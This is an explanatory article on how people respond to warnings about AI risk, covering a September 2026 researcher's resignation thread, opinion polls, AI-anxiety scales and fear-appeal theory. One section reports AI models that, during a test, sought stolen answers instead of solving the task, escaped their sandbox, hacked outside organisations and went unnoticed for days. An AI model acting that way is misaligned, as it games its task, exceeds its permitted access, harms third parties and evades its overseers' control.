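# How people respond to warnings about AI: anxiety, fatalism, panic and preparedness

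## Warnings about AI and the terms used to study responses to them

An AI risk message is any public statement that artificial intelligence may cause serious harm, from job loss to human extinction. Researchers and company leaders have issued many since 2023. Research on how people respond covers how worried they become, whether worry leads them to act or to give up, whether crowds panic and how households prepare. Few studies deal with AI itself, so most of the terms come from research on health scares, nuclear war, climate change and disasters.

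Public attention jumped in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The Hindustan Times article *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprinted most of his thread. Coxon accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends.

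Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that he considered the risk from present models low but worried about a later superintelligence, arising from AI systems that build better AI systems. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, added that concern generally rises with seniority, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

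The thread got far more views than earlier ones like it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported more than 100 million within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, a nearly identical complaint, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. X's own count for Coxon's thread later reached 171 million, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, so these numbers overstate how many people read the text and don't show how many believed it. Google searches for "will AI kill us all" rose by more than 5,000% from the previous month, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*, though they may have started from a very small base.

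Politicians and executives responded quickly. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay in favour of a collective slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind backed him in writing.

### Earlier warnings

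Coxon's argument had been circulating for more than three years. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The open letter has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the danger. A one-sentence statement published at the end of that month declared that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

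In 2025, two works gave warnings about AI a specific scenario and timeline. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the scenario *AI 2027* on 3 April and said it was strikingly plausible that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the decade. According to a co-author's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents in the scenario improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research itself. Later that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligent AI could form goals that conflict with human interests. Jansatta's *हमारे पास एक दशक का समय भी नहीं है* quoted Soares as putting the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at above 50%.

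The warnings rested mostly on argument until July 2026, when there was an incident to point to. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes what happened. OpenAI had removed the safety restrictions from two models, one of them unreleased, and was testing their hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to have no route to the internet. On one task the models looked for existing answers instead of solving the problem. Without being told to, they broke out of the sandbox, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. They were outside the sandbox for several days before OpenAI noticed. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken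 into three organisations during supposedly sealed tests, as early as April.

The damage seems to have been limited. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the event "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Both companies paused some of their tests (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow the automation of AI research.

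The incident is one possible explanation for Coxon's reach. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggested that it gave the public a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Lichtenberg put more weight on public anger about data centres, which had turned into majority opposition in the spring of 2026. He also suggested that Coxon's reach could be the result of what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience in September is not evidence of whether he was right.

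### Harm, time horizon and request

Warnings about AI describe different kinds of harm. Some concern jobs, such as the mid-2026 open letter on near-term economic disruption that the Center for AI Safety covered in *AISN #77*. Others concern misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm; the usual examples are cyberattacks and the making of a deadly pathogen. A third kind concerns loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them. Most talk of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future, belongs to this third kind. The 2023 pause letter mentioned propaganda, unemployment and loss of control in a single paragraph, so any of them could have alarmed a reader. The kind of harm people expect affects what they do next. Someone who expects to lose a job can save money or retrain, and someone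 who expects a cyberattack on the power grid can store water, but a household can't take any comparable step against extinction.

The messages also differ in timeframe and strength. The extinction statement had no date, Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, and Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Coxon reported what AI developers believe *could* happen, while Hubinger gave odds. His odds are a personal judgement, as there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a rate. A listener who hears both in one news item may easily remember a single, firmer claim that AI will kill everyone by 2030.

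Finally, warnings differ in whether they give their audience anything to do. The signatories of the pause letter addressed laboratories and, failing them, governments. Coxon ended his thread by appealing to fellow researchers to "call for different conditions". Forlini complained that this left everyone else with nothing to do. When a friend of hers, an arts reporter, asked what to do about the coming apocalypse, Forlini could find no answer in the thread. She overstated the problem when she wrote that Coxon pointed to no remedy, since he mentioned agreements between American laboratories and a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But neither is within an ordinary reader's power, and the suggestion to call one's legislators came from other people on social media. Forlini also expected the thread to produce more anxiety than change, and her evidence for this psychological prediction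 was her own impression.

Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. The standard example is a poster about lung cancer that urges smokers to quit. Coxon's thread was a fear appeal to his former colleagues, but for most of the people who saw it, it described a threat without suggesting what they should do.

### The basic terms

A household beside a river, on the day of a flood warning, can illustrate most of the vocabulary.

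Fear is the response to a danger that seems close, such as floodwater at the garden wall. Worry is a train of thought about what may go wrong, as when a homeowner goes over the insurance policy at two in the morning. Anxiety is a more lasting unease, in both body and mind, about something uncertain. The homeowner might grow tense whenever it rains, even months after the flood. Therapists call it anticipatory anxiety when the feared event has yet to happen. CBS News used the term in *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) for the effect of extinction forecasts.

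AI anxiety is fear or persistent unease about AI and its effects. It is not a recognised diagnosis, and it covers several different worries. One student interviewed by CBS News was anxious about society's reliance on AI, and another about privacy. A therapist traced much of his clients' anxiety to the job market.

Perceived threat combines how severe a person thinks a danger is with how likely they think it is to reach them. A family living on a hill may believe a coming flood will be severe but perceive little threat to themselves because they don't expect the water to reach them.

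Efficacy comes in three forms. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out an action, such as filling and lifting sandbags before a flood. Response efficacy is the belief that the action would reduce the danger, in this case that the sandbags would keep the water out. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can reduce the danger, for example that everyone on a street could raise the bank together. A person may have a lot of one form and little of another. For example, almost anyone can write to a legislator about AI, but many will doubt that the letter would change anything.

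Fatalism is the belief that an outcome is fixed whatever anyone does. The neighbour who says the river will take the house if it is going to, and goes to bed, is a fatalist. A pessimist, by contrast, can think disaster is likely but avoidable. Coxon wrote that he was optimistic about coordination. Soares gives humanity worse than even odds, but his institute has published a paper on the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI progress. Clark described the paper in *Import AI 421*.

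Disengagement means turning away from a threat by avoiding information, denying it or ceasing to act on it. For example, a resident might switch off the radio when a flood bulletin begins. To others, this can look like calm. The Indian Express editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* joked that AI "just needs to get in line" behind nuclear weapons and heat waves. The joke shows how a person can fully accept a warning and then ignore it, though one editorial can't show how common that response is.

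Household preparedness is the supplies, plans and skills that let a household cope with a disruption without outside help. Examples include three days' drinking water, a torch and an agreed meeting place. Michael Mills, who studies doomsday preparation at the University of Kent, distinguishes this ordinary readiness from prepping, which is preparation for disasters lasting weeks, months or longer (Walker, 2026, *The internet's latest obsession*). Newspapers tend to call any rush to the shops panic, but disaster researchers use the word much more narrowly.

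### From message to behaviour

A response to a warning passes through several steps, and it can stop or change direction at any of them.

1. The message reaches a person, who decides whether to trust the speaker. Critics of the September warnings suspected the companies of exaggerating in order to raise their valuations. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, which makes that charge hard to press against him personally.
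2. The person judges the threat: how bad it would be, and how likely to reach them.
3. They judge how much control anyone has. All three kinds of efficacy enter here, and so does fatalism.
4. An emotion follows, which may be fear, anger, hope or very little.
5. They do something, or nothing. They may write to a politician, buy tinned food, change their plans or stop reading the news.
6. The warning comes again. The person now remembers the last one, and whether anything happened.

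The order is a simplification. People often feel afraid before they consider how likely the danger is, and the fear affects their judgement. Someone who has just bought a generator may also come to think the danger is greater because they bought it.

Researchers have to measure stated concern, distress and behaviour separately, because each can change without the others. Stated concern is what a person tells an interviewer. Distress is the harm that worry does to daily life; the therapist Jenny Matthews told CBS News that she looks for the point at which worry consumes a person's days. Behaviour is what an observer could record. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an essay on the blog SmarterArticles, drew on a Yahoo/YouGov survey of October 2025 in which 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots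 found them at least somewhat helpful. A person can consistently find current chatbots helpful and fear later systems, so the second figure could not have been predicted from the first.

Stated concern can rise while private belief stays the same. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a commentary from September 2026, described people as finally admitting a fear they already held. If that is right, pollsters would have recorded a surge in concern even though hardly anyone had changed their mind. An availability cascade would produce the same surge by actually changing people's minds. Researchers cannot distinguish the two from a single poll. They would have a better chance if they asked the same people the same questions in private, before and after the warning.

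Behaviour is no easier to interpret. Mills told Walker that modern preppers mostly react to uncertainty in general, and in the autumn of 2026 their concerns besides AI included a possible new war with Iran and official advice to keep supplies at home. A rise in bottled water sales is therefore weak evidence of fear of AI in particular. Search records have the same weakness. When searches for water purification tablets and foraging guides rose along with those about AI, the learning app company Nibble interpreted them as people discovering how much they did not know, an explanation that suits its business. These records may also miss the most distressed people, if they have stopped reading about AI, bought nothing and told pollsters that the subject does not interest them.

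## How common AI anxiety is and what it does to people

In September 2026 most American adults told pollsters that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Far fewer seem to worry about it from day to day, and hardly anyone has measured how often the worry interferes with sleep, work or family life.

### Polls after the September warnings

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17% believed AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Most news reports quoted the total, 63%. Its meaning depends heavily on how respondents understood "moderate". Someone who puts the chance at one in twenty might call it moderate, given the stakes, and so might someone who puts it at one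 in three. The 17% figure is easier to interpret. Those respondents were far more certain than Evan Hubinger, who had just alarmed the public with an estimate of more than 10%.

The firm also polled more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax, 55% to 65% of people in each of the six countries, including the United States, saw at least a moderate risk, and 22% to 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent. An average of 12% across the six expected near-certain destruction, which is lower than the American share.

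CBS News and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Those who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). "Serious harm" could mean anything from fraud to extinction, so this figure does not measure the same thing as the 73% that Quinnipiac University published ten days later.

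The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This is easier to agree with than Politico's answers, because a person who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be somewhat concerned that it could potentially happen. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm autonomously, which was the danger Coxon and Hubinger had mainly warned about.

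### What changed and what did not

Quinnipiac had asked one of its questions before the warnings, in mid-March, when 55% of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). By late September the figure was 53%. The difference is smaller than the March poll's 3.3-point margin of error, so three weeks of talk about extinction do not seem to have changed this opinion. The figure had already risen 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026.

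In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. The margin of error was three points, so the whole rise could be due to chance.

These changes may be small because both questions were about AI's effects now or in daily life, while the warnings were about a future catastrophe. A person can become more afraid of superintelligence without changing their mind about the chatbot they use. Inattention is a poor explanation, since 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Quinnipiac published no earlier figure for its survival question, so we can't tell from that poll whether the 73% was new.

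On 3 April 2023, soon after the letter calling for a pause in AI training, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) recorded 19% in the highest category of concern and 27% in the next, or 46% together. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that by September 2026 concern had risen among liberals, from 42% in 2023 to 61%, but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44% compared with 45%. The two measurements are more than three years apart, so the rise can't be attributed to Coxon's thread.

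Polls differ on how partisan the worry has become. CBS found that views did not closely follow age or party, and in the Politico poll 17% of each side thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. But in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The parties may differ more over how serious a problem AI is than over whether it could destroy humanity, but the polls asked questions too different for a close comparison.

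The longest regular series of surveys comes from the Pew Research Center. In June 2026, 52% of the 3,488 adults it surveyed were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase in concern came between 2021 and 2023. Among those under 30, concern has kept rising, and Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported that, for the first time, a majority of them (55%) were more concerned than excited.

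Worry about jobs probably explains much of the trend among young adults. Pew found that 73% of those under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. When Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten years, the share among 18- to 29-year-olds had risen from 62% to 75% in one year. An October AP-NORC poll, reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. But the jobs questions were asked before September, and young people's fears may have widened since.

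British surveys have found similar results. YouGov asked 1,287 UK adults whether AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, and 75% were concerned, 29% of them "very". When researchers ask about a wider range of harms, though, people mention ordinary ones. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found in June that 81% of adults thought AI would make it hard to tell whether information was fake, 77% mentioned the use of personal data without consent and 63% mentioned a greater chance of cybercrime. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten were worried about the economic effects and one in five thought AI would create civil unrest.

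### Concern in a poll and worry in daily life

When YouGov asked people how concerned they were about extinction, some may have reported how likely they thought it was, others how bad it would be, and others how anxious they felt. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, pointed out this problem. In April 2023 it therefore asked separate questions of 2,444 American adults recruited online, and weighted their answers to match the population.

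When asked how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society, an estimated 72% of people said only a little or not at all. The other 28% worried at least a fair amount, including fewer than 10% who worried a lot. Nine percent thought extinction was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought so within fifty. Asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

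These numbers are more than three years old, and no later national survey seems to have repeated the daily-worry question. The nearest substitutes measure slightly different things. In YouGov's *Survey* (2026), conducted between 31 March and 2 April, 1,099 American adults could choose any words that described their feelings about advances in AI. 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned", but only 23% chose "scared" and 14% "overwhelmed". While 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives, so a good many people seem to think AI will harm others but not themselves.

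That can't be the whole explanation, because extinction would affect every household. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they notice effects in their own lives.

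Many of the 27% may also have never considered the question before and given an answer they did not hold firmly. Rethink Priorities worried about such "pseudo-opinions" in its own survey. The title's "don't care" goes further than the data, because a ranking of political issues measures priorities, not distress. Someone may lie awake over AI and still vote on the cost of rent, particularly if no candidate offers to do anything about AI.

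The therapy provider Thriveworks came closer to asking about distress. In its *Survey*, about one American in four named AI as a source of anxiety. Thriveworks sells treatment for anxiety, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. Still, the result is close to YouGov's 23% who felt scared and to the 28% in 2023 who worried at least a fair amount. The three questions were different, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but all three figures are far below the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll.

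Results vary enormously with the question, as the table shows.

| Poll of US adults or voters | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
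| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Worry at least a fair amount about AI in daily life | 28% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Scared about advances in AI | 23% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI extinction at least moderately likely within ten years | 9% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | AI among the two most important issues | 6% |

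Answers also seem to depend on the surrounding questions. In early 2026 YouGov asked about a range of possible effects of technology, and 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about misinformation. AI is a technology, so the first figure should have been at least as high as the 46% who were concerned about AI alone in 2023, unless fear of AI had fallen. Other polls suggest it had risen. People may find extinction less worrying when it appears next to dangers they meet every week.

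### Who worries most

Clearer Thinking studied 16 concerns about AI and found that demographic traits such as age, sex and politics explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned respondents were. The rest must come from other things, such as experience, temperament or sources of information. Women and more spiritual people were slightly more worried.

*P(doom) versus AI optimism* surveyed 402 American adults about AI's impact on themselves and on society. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, but the study used it for extreme negative attitudes, such as the belief that AI will take over the world. Most participants disagreed with statements of that kind. Those with more favourable views of AI tended to be less lonely, more agreeable and more comfortable with technology. They also scored lower on neuroticism, a personality trait marked by frequent negative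 emotion.

This does not mean that loneliness causes fear of AI. A lonely person may have fewer friends to talk to about a frightening article, but someone who is generally gloomy may also rate both their friendships and the future of AI badly. The results also don't show whether the pessimists are wrong, since sociable, calm people can misjudge a danger too, by underestimating it.

### How researchers measure AI anxiety

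Psychologists measure AI anxiety with questionnaires in which people rate how much they agree with statements. A higher score means more anxiety, but which worries count toward the score depends on the statements.

The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang developed in Taiwan, is among the best-known measures of AI anxiety. People rate each of its 21 statements from 1 to 7. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review, describes the scale's four parts: learning (unease about having to master AI products), job replacement (the loss of work to machines), sociotechnical blindness (dependence on AI and the exclusion of humans), and AI configuration (fear of humanlike AI). Eight statements concern learning and six concern job replacement, so those two parts make up two thirds of the scale.

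Wang and Wang chose this balance because they wanted to predict whether people would be motivated to learn about AI, and unease about learning is an obvious thing to measure for that purpose. One statement is about AI getting out of control and malfunctioning, but none is about human extinction. A confident programmer who is convinced that AI will kill everyone could therefore score lower than a retired person who is only nervous about using a new phone.

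The name of the third part comes from the philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who argued that people become anxious when they picture AI acting entirely by itself and overlook the humans who design and run it. On this view, fear of runaway AI is partly a mistake. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 made that view harder to defend. Humans had set up the test from which OpenAI's models escaped, which fits Johnson and Verdicchio's point, but a person who worries about such an event is not obviously confused.

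Jian Li and Jin-Song Huang divided AI anxiety more finely, into eight dimensions that Jo lists as privacy violations, biased behaviour, job replacement, learning, existential risk, ethical violations, artificial consciousness and lack of transparency. Fear of catastrophe is a separate dimension, but only one of eight, so a researcher who reports a single total can easily overlook it.

Li and Huang also suggested that these fears can come from a bad experience with AI, from seeing or hearing of it harming others, from media coverage of its dangers, or from a basic unease about something so uncertain. An AI risk message would work mainly through the media route. Studies that report only total anxiety scores can't separate the effect of such a message from that of, for example, a bad experience with a new AI program at work.

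Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, tried to measure deeper fears in Saudi Arabia. Between July and December 2023 they recruited 300 people through social media, excluding anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis. They used an existing questionnaire of 13 yes-or-no statements about death, fate, emptiness, meaninglessness, guilt and condemnation, such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." They kept the wording of each statement but put a phrase before it asking people to answer in terms of recent AI development.

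They reported that 96% of participants had a fear of death related to AI, 93% feared condemnation and 79% felt emptiness. There are good reasons to distrust these figures:

- A single anxious answer seems to have been enough to count. On the two statements about emptiness, 52% and 57% gave the anxious answer, and the total of 79% is higher than either.
- There was no comparison group that answered without the added phrase, so the researchers could not separate fear of AI from an ordinary fear of death.
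- Nearly half the participants, 48%, said they were unaware of recent AI developments such as ChatGPT.
- In the published table, 82% answered "no" to the statement "I know life has meaning". That is hard to believe of any general population and suggests that people misread the statement or that someone recorded the answers the wrong way round.

When asked a plain question about work, 45% of the same participants agreed at least partly that they feared AI would replace them in their jobs. That figure is more believable than the 96%.

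The choice of scale may also explain conflicting findings about age. Jo cites a large study in which AI anxiety was particularly high among retirees and people over 60, but the Associated Press poll found more concern among the young. If the study's scale gave much weight to learning new technology, older people would score higher, while younger people have more to lose from changes in the job market.

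### Therapists' reports and evidence of harm

In October 2026, therapists described clients who brought up AI's effects on humanity's future as well as on their own careers. Candice Thompson, who has practised for more than 17 years and treats many technology workers in Silicon Valley, said she now discusses AI worries regularly. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* quoted her as saying she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her clinical career.

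A fuller version of these accounts in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat describes a workshop in Oregon where Rachel Wood, a therapist who studies technology's psychological effects, asked a group of psychologists whether clients raised existential fears about AI. About half said yes. This is the closest thing to a measure of how common such fears are, but it counts therapists rather than clients. A psychologist with one such client among fifty would have answered yes, and some may have attended a workshop on AI and therapy because their clients had mentioned AI.

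In one severe case, a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire who has obsessive-compulsive disorder thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading the latest predictions of doom. She compared it to a thorn in her shoe that kept pricking her while she got on with other things, and said she felt that constant thinking would somehow keep her safe. She had also just learned that people were using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, so even here the extinction warnings were not the only trigger. Her disorder probably affected how she reacted, and The Week reported that distress over AI may feel more intense to people who already have a diagnosis.

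Before September, therapists had mostly described a different fear, that of becoming useless. The New York psychologist Harvey Lieberman said in January 2026 that this was the fear he heard most often, according to Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*. In March the Irish psychologist Elaine Ryan reported people asking "Where do I fit now?", in Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*. The change by October may reflect the warnings, or it may equally reflect journalists choosing questions and therapists to suit their stories, which were about jobs in January and the end of the world in October.

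Jo's review is the most thorough attempt to bring this material into psychiatry. It sorts AI anxiety into five categories:

- Competence and adaptation: the fear of being unable to keep up.
- Job and role loss, including the loss of identity that work provides.
- Distrust and loss of control, where the worry is about surveillance or decisions that nobody can explain. "Control" here means control over one's own life, and has little to do with AI escaping human control.
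- Identity and the boundary between humans and machines, such as confusion over whether a chatbot is a tool or a being.
- Existential and catastrophic fear about the future, which Jo thinks warnings from prominent experts may strengthen.

One kind of AI anxiety can lead to another. A person who can't keep up with AI at work may start to fear losing the job, and general distrust of AI may grow into fear for humanity. Jo therefore treats AI anxiety as a source of stress that can worsen existing problems. A clinician should ask whether the fear is out of proportion to the real danger and whether it has harmed the patient's sleep, work or relationships. When the patient fears extinction, the harm is easier to assess than the proportion, because experts disagree widely about how large the danger is.

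Evidence that AI anxiety causes illness is weak. Jo cites a study of 217 Romanian adults in which people with more stress from AI technology also had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. The stress scores accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety symptoms. The researchers measured everything at one time, so they can't tell whether the stress caused the symptoms. Anxious people may find new technology more stressful, or a bad job may cause both problems. The questionnaire also covered general stress from technology, so it did not measure fear of AI.

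Another weakness of much of the other research is that it uses convenience samples, made up of whoever is easy to reach. People who answer a social media post about AI anxiety are likely to have strong feelings about AI. Researchers can use such a sample to help test a questionnaire, but not to estimate what share of a country is anxious.

Studies of AI *use* are different from studies of anxiety about AI, although news articles often mix them. Thriveworks, for example, mentioned a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* straight after its own figure on AI anxiety. That study, of more than 20,000 American adults, linked heavier AI use to more symptoms of depression, anxiety and irritability. Heavy use may make people feel worse, or people who feel bad may turn to chatbots for company. Either way, the study doesn't show how hearing that AI might kill them affects people.

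### Comparison with nuclear and climate anxiety

Earlier research on fear of nuclear war had similar problems. Around 1980 the American psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack gave questionnaires about nuclear weapons to more than a thousand school students and found that many were deeply troubled. But their sample was not representative, and the questions themselves may have prompted the fear. The psychiatrist Robert Coles, who interviewed children at length, found such fears mainly among children from well-off families whose parents were active against nuclear weapons.

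Better surveys followed, including a large annual study of American high-school seniors. The share of seniors who often worried about nuclear war roughly quadrupled between the mid-1970s and 1982, to around three in ten. Other researchers listed nuclear war among many other worries so as not to draw attention to it, and Californian adolescents still ranked it near the top, though behind the death of a parent. Nuclear fear was therefore real and fairly common, but worrying often does not mean being unable to cope, and most of this research could not show whether the fear had damaged anyone's health.

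In a later Finnish study, Kari Poikolainen and colleagues followed adolescents for five years and found that those who had frequently feared nuclear war were more likely to develop common mental disorders as young adults. The researchers measured the fear first, so later illness can't have caused it, but an anxious temperament could have caused both.

In 2021, the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried and 84% were at least moderately worried. More than 45% said their feelings had a negative effect on their daily lives, such as their sleep, concentration or relationships. More than half agreed that humanity was doomed. Those who thought their government had failed or betrayed them tended to be more distressed.

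Hickman's team also used a single online survey, without a standard clinical measure, so the study could not show that climate anxiety caused the impairment. People in poorer countries and in places already suffering from climate change tended to report more impairment. Some of their distress may have come from heat, floods and lost income rather than from warnings about the future.

The threat of extinction from AI is more like nuclear war than climate change, because both catastrophes would be sudden and few people have experienced any part of either in advance. But teenagers in 1982 knew that nuclear weapons existed and had destroyed two cities, while superintelligence does not yet exist. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, prefers the comparison with climate change. She told interviewers in October that people sense something deeply wrong and feel that action may be futile, so their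 depression becomes diffuse. She is describing what the feeling is like, so her comparison isn't evidence of how common it is.

Hickman's 45% also cannot be used to estimate how many people AI warnings have harmed, because it covers only young people and includes countries where climate change already does damage. To get a comparable figure for AI, someone would have to ask a representative sample, in the same way, whether fear of AI affects their sleep, work or relationships. Even that figure would not show whether warnings were the cause, and nobody appears to have surveyed the same people before and after the warnings of September 2026.

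## How fear and a sense of efficacy shape the response to a warning

If two people are equally worried about AI, one may write to a legislator while the other stops reading the news. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tried to predict how people will respond to frightening messages, mostly ones about smoking, disease and road accidents. In their two best-known theories, the response depends on both how much a danger frightens people and what they believe they can do about it.

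### From threat to response

Early researchers treated fear as a drive, like hunger, that pushes people to act until it goes away. They expected moderate fear to persuade best, because people would shut out a very frightening message. Experiments gave this idea little support, and most researchers dropped it in the 1970s. By then the psychologist Howard Leventhal had suggested that a frightened person may try to control the danger and, separately, to control the fear. A smoker who sees a television warning about lung cancer can control the danger by quitting, or control the fear by changing the channel. Leventhal did not specify what determines which response a person chooses.

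Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983, focuses on how people control a danger. In the theory, a person makes two judgements. Suppose a bank warns a customer that criminals are using AI to imitate relatives' voices and ask for money, and advises her to hang up and ring the relative's usual number.

She first judges the threat by how much she could lose and how likely the criminals are to call her. She weighs this against the rewards of changing nothing, such as the ease of trusting a familiar voice. She then judges whether she can cope, which depends on whether ringing back would expose the fraud (response efficacy) and whether she could bring herself to hang up on what sounds like her grandson in tears (self-efficacy). This judgment also includes the drawbacks of acting, which might be the embarrassment of having doubted a real grandson.

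In Rogers's theory, a person who receives a warning is most motivated to follow the advice if both the threat and her ability to cope seem high. If the threat seems high but she thinks the advice is useless or too hard, Rogers expected a stronger threat to have no effect or even to make her less willing to follow the advice. He gave less attention to what she would do instead. Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, considered this the main gap in the theory, since the theory explains why fear appeals succeed but not how they fail.

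The communication researcher Kim Witte tried to fill the gap in 1992 by joining Rogers's two judgements to Leventhal's two kinds of control. In her extended parallel process model, the customer goes through these steps:

1. She judges the threat. If it seems trivial or unlikely to reach her, she ignores the message and never considers the advice.
2. If it seems serious and likely to reach her, she becomes afraid, and the fear makes her consider whether the advice would work and whether she could follow it. If the message doesn't tell her, she relies on past experience and on what she already believes.
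3. If efficacy seems high, she controls the danger by following the advice.
4. If efficacy seems low, she controls the fear. She may deny the threat ("they only go after rich people"), avoid thinking about it, or decide that the bank is trying to manipulate her and reject the message for that reason. Psychologists call this last response reactance.

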